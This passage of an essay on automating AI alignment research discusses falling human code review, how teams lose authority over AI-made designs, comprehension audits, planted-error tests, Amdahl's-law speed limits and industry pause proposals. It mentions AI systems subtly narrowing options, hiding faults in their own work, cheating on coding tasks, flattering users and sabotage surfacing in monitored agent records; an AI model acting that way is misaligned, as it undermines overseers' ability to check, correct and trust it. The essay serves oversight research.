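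The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

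The company's usual signs of quality barely changed. Engineers merged about the same proportion of pull requests and later reversed a slightly smaller proportion. Reviewers took about 20 percent longer over pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written than over similar ones by the same author, and commented on them slightly more. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they point out that many defects never lead to a reversal. A reviewer who approves without commenting may still have read the code carefully. The study covers a single company that was unusually keen on AI, and its developers chose when to start using the tools.

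AI reviewers may not restore people's understanding of the work. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who had adopted AI review did not find it easier to keep up with the volume and pace of reviews.

There are signs of the same pressure in AI development. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined open-source AI projects on GitHub. People still reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, as they had in early 2024. But by mid-2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 46 percent of its early-2024 level for these changes and to 36 percent for changes with traceable AI use. Much AI use leaves no trace, so the comparison between the two groups is weak, but both declines are large.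 Bodkin and colleagues also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

### How a design team loses track

Bounded questions do much to protect a team from approving designs it no longer understands. If a program checks a proof, it doesn't matter how tired the reviewers are. The team loses authority mostly through decisions made between one question and the next, and it may not notice, because each step looks reasonable.

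People can start to lose their understanding of a design when an AI lists the options they choose from. Suppose a team asks an AI how to improve its monitor, and the AI suggests a larger network, more training examples, or a second monitor that votes alongside the first. The team discusses all three thoroughly and picks one, but none of them changes the definition of a false report, which might have helped most. The AI need not be hiding anything, since a bias in how it chooses among acceptable answers would be enough to shorten the list. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose aims differ enough from his superior's also prefers to withhold information that would make her own investigation easier. A team can protect itself by listing its own options before it asks the AI.

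Early answers then become harder to change as later ones build on them. The team measured λ on the AI's data set, trained the model with the λ it chose, and tested the monitor on false reports from that model. Suppose somebody now finds a better data set, and the improvement is worth 200 hours of work. Replacing the data set at the beginning would have taken 85 hours, and the team would have done it. Now the team would also have to repeat the sweep and the monitor's trial, which would take another 300 hours, so it keeps the original data set. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar arrangement, in which an agent starts work without approval and the principal can stop it later at some loss to herself. She steps in only if the loss she would prevent is greater than the loss from stopping the work.

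Eventually nobody may be able to rebuild a part. Suppose an AI wrote the labelling program that defines a false report, and only AI has changed it since. The team can still reject a change, but it can't write a different one, so its only alternative to accepting the AI's changes is to stop. It also learns less about the program with each change, which makes the next one harder to check. Bodkin and colleagues trace this worry to Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation can make systems harder to oversee because the operators' own abilities deteriorate. Bowkis and colleagues expect that, late in the automation of alignment research, people will resemble a funding body judging the results of a grant. Such a body can withhold money, but it doesn't design the experiments.

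### Testing who decides

A team can't observe E directly but can estimate it. Before anyone opens the AI's answer to a design question, each person can write down which option they would choose and why. Suppose the team does this for 20 questions with three options each and agrees with the AI on 12. Guessing would produce about seven matches. If people either know the answer or guess, 12 matches suggest that they know it about 40 percent of the time, though with so few questions the true figure could be anywhere from near zero to 70 percent.

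Agreement can be misleading because people who have worked with an AI for months may learn to predict its habits without understanding the problem, or may make the same mistake as the AI. When they disagree, the AI may have found something better, which is often why the team asked it. The written reasons are therefore more useful than the score. The method also works only for choices, not for work such as a long proof, whose text people can't predict and don't need to.

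Planting errors is more direct, and the team could already do it to test the people who review its data set. The mammogram study shows how to do it well. The team should plant the errors after a long run of correct answers, present them as the AI's own work, and mix them into a normal day, because people are least alert when a system has been reliable and they are busy. Somebody must list the errors and remove them all afterwards. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 70 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 88 percent.

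A test that asks reviewers to find planted errors misses the kinds of error that nobody thinks to plant. It also measures a narrower ability than designing. A reviewer may spot a false-report rate copied from the wrong run but have no opinion on whether a penalty is a sensible way to make a model truthful.

Asking people to explain their choices is a better test of that kind of understanding. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" for AI companies. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as a change to a training recipe, and call in the people responsible at short notice for a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. Those people explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail, without using AI to analyse anything or compose answers. For every important question about the design, at least one of them must have a good answer. Nobody has to explain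 why a neural network behaves as it does, since no one in the field can. If the group fails, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until the group understands it.

Auditors need only a sample. If a share f of all pieces of work would fail, n random audits find at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If people don't understand 25 percent of the designs they approve, 17 random audits give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one such design. If the share is 5 percent, it takes 90 audits. Random audits are far better at detecting a general loss of understanding than a single neglected part, so auditors should also pick some work because it looks risky.

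Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that people might cram before the meeting, that auditors might lack expertise or independence, and that nobody has yet tried the scheme. An audit can also pass a team that understands its design but didn't choose it. Someone who has studied the AI's reasons for preferring λ = 3 may explain them perfectly without having considered another kind of penalty. To find out, the auditors would have to ask which alternatives people considered before they saw the AI's recommendation, and look for a dated note that confirms their answer.

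The simplest thing to record is how often people reject the AI's advice. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often a superior overrules a subordinate and correcting for self-censorship, because a subordinate who expects a refusal may never make the proposal. An AI trained on human approval may likewise tend to propose what people will accept.

Even without self-censorship, the rate is ambiguous. In the simplest version of the model, where α is the probability that the principal and the adviser prefer the same project, she overrules him only when both are informed and they disagree, which happens in a share

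E × e × (1 − α)

of cases. With e = 0.9 and α = 0.8, the rate is about 11 percent if E = 0.6 and about 2 percent if E = 0.1. But a team with E = 0.6 would also reject about 2 percent of the advice if the AI agreed with it 97 percent of the time. A low rate could therefore mean excellent advice or inattentive people. At the software company, engineers merged much the same share of pull requests while the share that got a written comment nearly halved, so anyone who tracked only rejections would have missed the change.

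When a team rejects few of the AI's recommendations, it can plant some deliberately bad ones to find out whether the advice is good or the team can no longer judge it. If the team rejects 2 percent of the real advice and 90 percent of the planted advice, the real advice is probably good, at least by the standards the team can apply. If it still rejects 2 percent of the real advice but only 10 percent of the planted advice, the AI is making most of the decisions, and the team should hand over fewer questions until it can judge the answers again.

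## What human control of the design costs in speed

Handing over fewer questions to AI slows a project. AI can do part of the work faster than people could, but the part that people keep limits how fast the whole project can go.

Let h be the fraction of the original work that people keep, measured by the time it took before the team used AI. Suppose that AI does the rest s times faster than people did. The project then runs

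1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

times as fast as before. If the AI's part takes no time at all, this becomes 1/h. Computer scientists call the rule Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* applies it to organisations and reports that human code review became a bottleneck at the company as Claude produced more code.

| Share of the work people keep | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI takes no time |
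|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI works ten times as fast as people, cutting the human share of the work from 20 to 5 percent nearly doubles the project's speed. With AI that works a hundred times as fast, the same cut makes the project three and a half times as fast. Human control therefore slows a project by a larger factor as AI gets faster.

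The time people spend delegating also counts towards h, the share of the work left to them. In the comments on Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), one reader claimed that AIs able to do week-long machine learning tasks could speed up safety work 5 to 10 times, even without interesting ideas of their own. Another objected that AI would need to take over more than 90 percent of the work to achieve that, because people lose time communicating with it and correcting its mistakes, and often need the details of an experiment to learn anything from it. For example, if people spend one hour explaining and checking for every ten hours of work they hand over, a team that hands over 90 percent still has work equivalent to 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the original. It can therefore go at most 5.3 times faster, compared with 10 times if delegating took no time.

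Human control slows a project less if the project has to wait for something else anyway. Suppose building the truthful model would take 200 days without AI: 40 days of decisions and checks that people want to keep, 60 days of waiting for training runs, and 100 days of other work. If AI does the other work in no time, the project takes 100 days. Cutting the decisions and checks from 40 days to 10 would still leave a 70-day project. OpenAI says computing power limits its research and may become a greater limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

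### When capabilities research needs fewer people

Slower alignment research is harmful mainly if capabilities research doesn't wait for it. Suppose the next generation of AI needs four years of capabilities research and four years of alignment research at the old pace. If people still do 5 percent of the capabilities work and 20 percent of the alignment work, the capabilities research takes at least 2.4 months and the alignment research at least 9.6. The more capable system could be ready about seven months before anyone knows how to align it. If its developer doesn't wait, and the next two generations go the same way, alignment research ends up almost two years behind.

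People may well do a smaller share of the work in capabilities research than in alignment, because more of it has a score that AI can improve by trial and error. Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that evaluation is a problem there too. An AI that cheats on coding tasks or flatters its users also slows capabilities research, so companies have commercial reasons to fix these faults. But he warns that the fixes might arrive too late if progress is rapid, and that mistakes in other fields may matter less than mistakes in alignment.

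Alignment research also starts with fewer resources. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in one week of July 2026, about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. For research driven by AI, the share was about 12 percent. Raj notes in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic cautions that this is an imperfect measure of effort, since safety research can take a lot of time without needing much computing power.

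### Plans for handing over the research

Carlsmith proposes first automating the research that people can check through experiments or formal methods, then using it to make the rest easier to check. Automated researchers could run many experiments on using AI to help people evaluate difficult work, interpreting what happens inside a network, and detecting scheming models. If this succeeded, people would have better grounds for trusting AI with conceptual questions. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build a safe AI researcher at the level of top human experts without major conceptual advances that experiments can't test.

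He is less sure how much methods such as splitting up an evaluation will help. A large team of ordinary crowd workers would probably struggle to judge a new result in string theory, even in small pieces, and human experts might have the same trouble with superhuman research. If people stepped in only when they found a problem, as he suggests, most human work would no longer slow the AI down. But they would then be vetoing designs instead of making them, and their authority would depend on how many of the problems they noticed.

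According to Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, Yudkowsky and Wentworth object that if people train an AI to do research they don't know how to do, it may simply repeat their own bad ideas in a convincing form. Clymer replies that people don't need to know the right answers if they can recognise good ways of reaching them. He would train agents on questions about which the graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and reward them for handling evidence well. To test the agents, developers could withhold everything written after 2020 from the training data and check whether the agents rediscover later results.

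For this to work, Clymer says, the agents must not start out seriously misaligned, and they must not become so as their research gets harder, perhaps by monitoring one another. He compares them with the researchers they would replace, who are also a little biased and eager to please. A commenter objected that "slop" means work that is subtly bad and hard to tell from good work. Another argued that agents trained to look earnest may have unstable or confused goals, and that a group of them correcting one another could end up with any goals. Human institutions often correct themselves, as Clymer says, but the second commenter pointed out that people have long experience of how human goals change and none of how an AI's might.

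Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers a more complete hand-over, in which AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, manage outside threats and make strategic decisions. These AIs must not be scheming, and they must do good work on open-ended tasks that nobody can check and show good judgement where feedback is poor. The hope is that AIs that start out good enough will make the next generation more aligned and wiser, so people needn't begin with a perfect system. The essay calls the range of good-enough starting points a "Basin of Good Deference" and says it is unclear how easy it is to reach.

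Redwood Research advises handing over to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires, because weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. Even these might work more than 30 times faster than people. If one did 80 percent of a project at 30 times human speed and people did the rest, the whole project would go only 4.4 times faster, which is why Redwood's essay expects human work to become uncompetitive soon after a hand-over is possible. The essay estimates a better than 90 percent chance that a well-prepared hand-over would succeed with a lead of about a month over rivals, but this is a judgement with no calculation behind it.

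The same essay describes a more gradual path that would suit a team trying to keep control of the design. People could hand over some kinds of task completely and keep others, such as strategy, until they have an AI they trust with those too. The essay also calls deferring to AI in a rush hugely risky and says buying more time would be far better.

Leike aims to build an AI researcher as good as the people doing alignment research now, and one "that we trust more than ourselves to do this research well". Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* traces this aim to 2023, when Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team. They argued that people can't reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. A human-level AI researcher seemed a more manageable target, and it could then help with the harder problem.

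The article also explains why current systems do not merit that trust. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, says that training discourages a model from pointing out faults in its own work, because doing so would lower its score. If one generation of AI helps to train the next, it could pass on these blind spots, which could grow within months.

The commenter who doubted the fivefold speed-up believes that alignment requires a person to understand intelligence and agency deeply, and that week-long machine learning tasks probably don't make up more than 90 percent of the path to it. If so, people may have to do at least a tenth of the work themselves, and slowing the development of more capable systems would give them time to do it. Carlsmith wants developers to hold back, but he doubts that they will manage a long global pause, and he thinks that with only a short one the outcome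 depends largely on whether people can automate alignment research safely. How much of the design people can keep therefore depends on how much of the work AI can do and how much time they could realistically gain.

### How much of the research people still do

Anthropic rates its research tasks on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint, Claude "led" 26 percent of the work by August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading a task meant that Claude could complete most of it from a general request while a person supervised. Claude either led or did large parts under close direction on more than 90 percent of the work, and it was fully autonomous on none.

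We can't calculate h from these figures. If the 26 percent took no time and everything else went on as before, research would be only 1.35 times faster, but Claude evidently speeds up much of the rest too. In March, 130 research staff estimated their output with Claude relative to what it would have been without AI, and the median answer was four times as much. A fourfold gain would require people to have kept at most a quarter of the original work. Anthropic suspects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that surveys like this are hard to calibrate. It also warns that research could accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it.

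Anthropic estimates that setting research directions makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. If people did only that part, the maximum speedup would be at least 11-fold. But a team that wants to keep control of the design also has to check and understand the work the AI returns.

Claude's judgement about research directions is improving, though the evidence for this is narrow. Anthropic selected 129 moments at which its researchers had gone down a wrong path and asked models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. On 127 moments at which the researchers had chosen well, the judging model rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 percent of the time.

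OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its agents worked 3.1 days for every day of human work, although a day of agent work isn't necessarily worth a day of human work. People still set the priorities, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. In the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* concludes that people decide what to do and agents take on "bounded pieces", which is close to the division the delegation proposal recommends.

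OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. Such a system would take over the decision that, under the proposal, is most important for people to keep.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* suggests that in mid-2026 agents were still far from doing such research well on their own. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 one question each from unpublished papers, with $3,000 for using the model and further credits for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without human help, except with one software bug. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

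The agents' first ideas were much like the authors', but they were poor at judging when the evidence had settled a question. One planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but chose its method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours because of small, weak tests, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. An AI reviewer they consulted never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course.

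Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in nearly all the same ways. But they studied only two papers, and the reviewers had answered the same questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. The researchers also don't know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended questions like these. Anthropic argues that it depends very little on them, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is true of capabilities research but not of alignment, the seven-month gap becomes more likely.

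### Keeping authority with less work

Asking the AI fewer, larger questions would mean writing fewer problem statements and acceptance tests, but it would leave the AI more choices, and the interventions at OpenAI suggest that people would still need to supervise. It seems better to save time by cutting human input that adds little. Prescribed workflows hindered Anthropic's agents, and researchers' ideas for fixing alignment failures didn't improve on what the agents found alone. People can leave the working method and much of the search to AI while still choosing the tests, interfaces and release rules.

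The study by Kirgis and colleagues suggests that people should also keep the decision to abandon a line of research. When an agent proposes abandoning one, a person could look at the evidence first. This might take an hour, and it would address the mistake that did the most damage to those two papers.

Preparing questions in advance moves human work to a time when nobody is waiting for it. Leaving out training time, suppose that of the 40 days people spend on the truthful model, 10 go to deciding what to ask and 30 to checking answers. If the team does 8 of those 10 days of work before the project starts, people hold it up for only 32 days, and the maximum speedup rises from 5 times to 6.25 times. The team can write the definition of a false report, the interfaces and the release rule long before it has an AI that can build the parts. But some questions depend on earlier answers, as the sweep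 of λ depends on the data set.

Checking only one answer in five would save much more, cutting those 30 days to 6. Combined with the advance work, this leaves 8 days of human work during the project and raises the limit to 25 times, although people still do 16 days of work in all.

Reviewing only a sample of the work can miss rare faults. Anthropic's monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 records of its agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious reach a person. If 100 of the 100,000 showed real sabotage, 50 records picked at random would include one of them only about 5 percent of the time. Ranking the records by seriousness should do far better, but the result then depends on the ranking program. A sample may be enough for a data set with thousands of similar entries, but the team should read in full the few decisions that shape everything else,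 such as a change to the labelling program.

### Calls to slow down

If alignment research still needs more human work than capabilities research after these savings, the remaining way to close the gap is to slow capabilities research. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted government regulation, while OpenAI's Sam Altman argued that companies would pace themselves. President Trump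 called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

A more specific proposal came in November, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree on a limit based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. They would not go past a set score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* notes that no binding deal exists and that Pachocki named no first threshold. He also concedes that the measure doesn't track the tasks people care about, and better reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score.

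On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities to safety work and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued and will make up for part of the delay. In the invented example above, a six-week pause would close about a fifth of the seven-month gap for one generation.

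Amodei also proposed principles for a federal law, one of which would limit how fast AI may improve itself, according to the Ukrainian version of the report, *Шість тижнів паузи й «стеля» для надрозуму* (2026). He considers it dangerous for AI to create its own successors without people. Such a law might in effect set a minimum for h. Critics nevertheless accuse Anthropic of "Handoverism", or planning to hand power to AI, and Amodei had replied to them at length on Twitter shortly before. Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers the dispute in *AI #196*, thinks Anthropic has no plan at all.

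A pause in one place can also shift work elsewhere. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing power used to train such models fell by 59.2 percent in the following week, but increased work on other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. Something similar could happen between companies. Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one laboratory would only change which one was ahead, and that a credible pause needs several companies in several countries that can verify one another's compliance. This would be harder to verify than limits on missiles, because training runs are much easier to hide than silos.

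ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) gives a more hopeful view of acting without an agreement. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to learn from, so the United States might lose part of its lead but probably not all. If that is right, American companies could give alignment research some of the extra months it needs, provided they all slowed down together.
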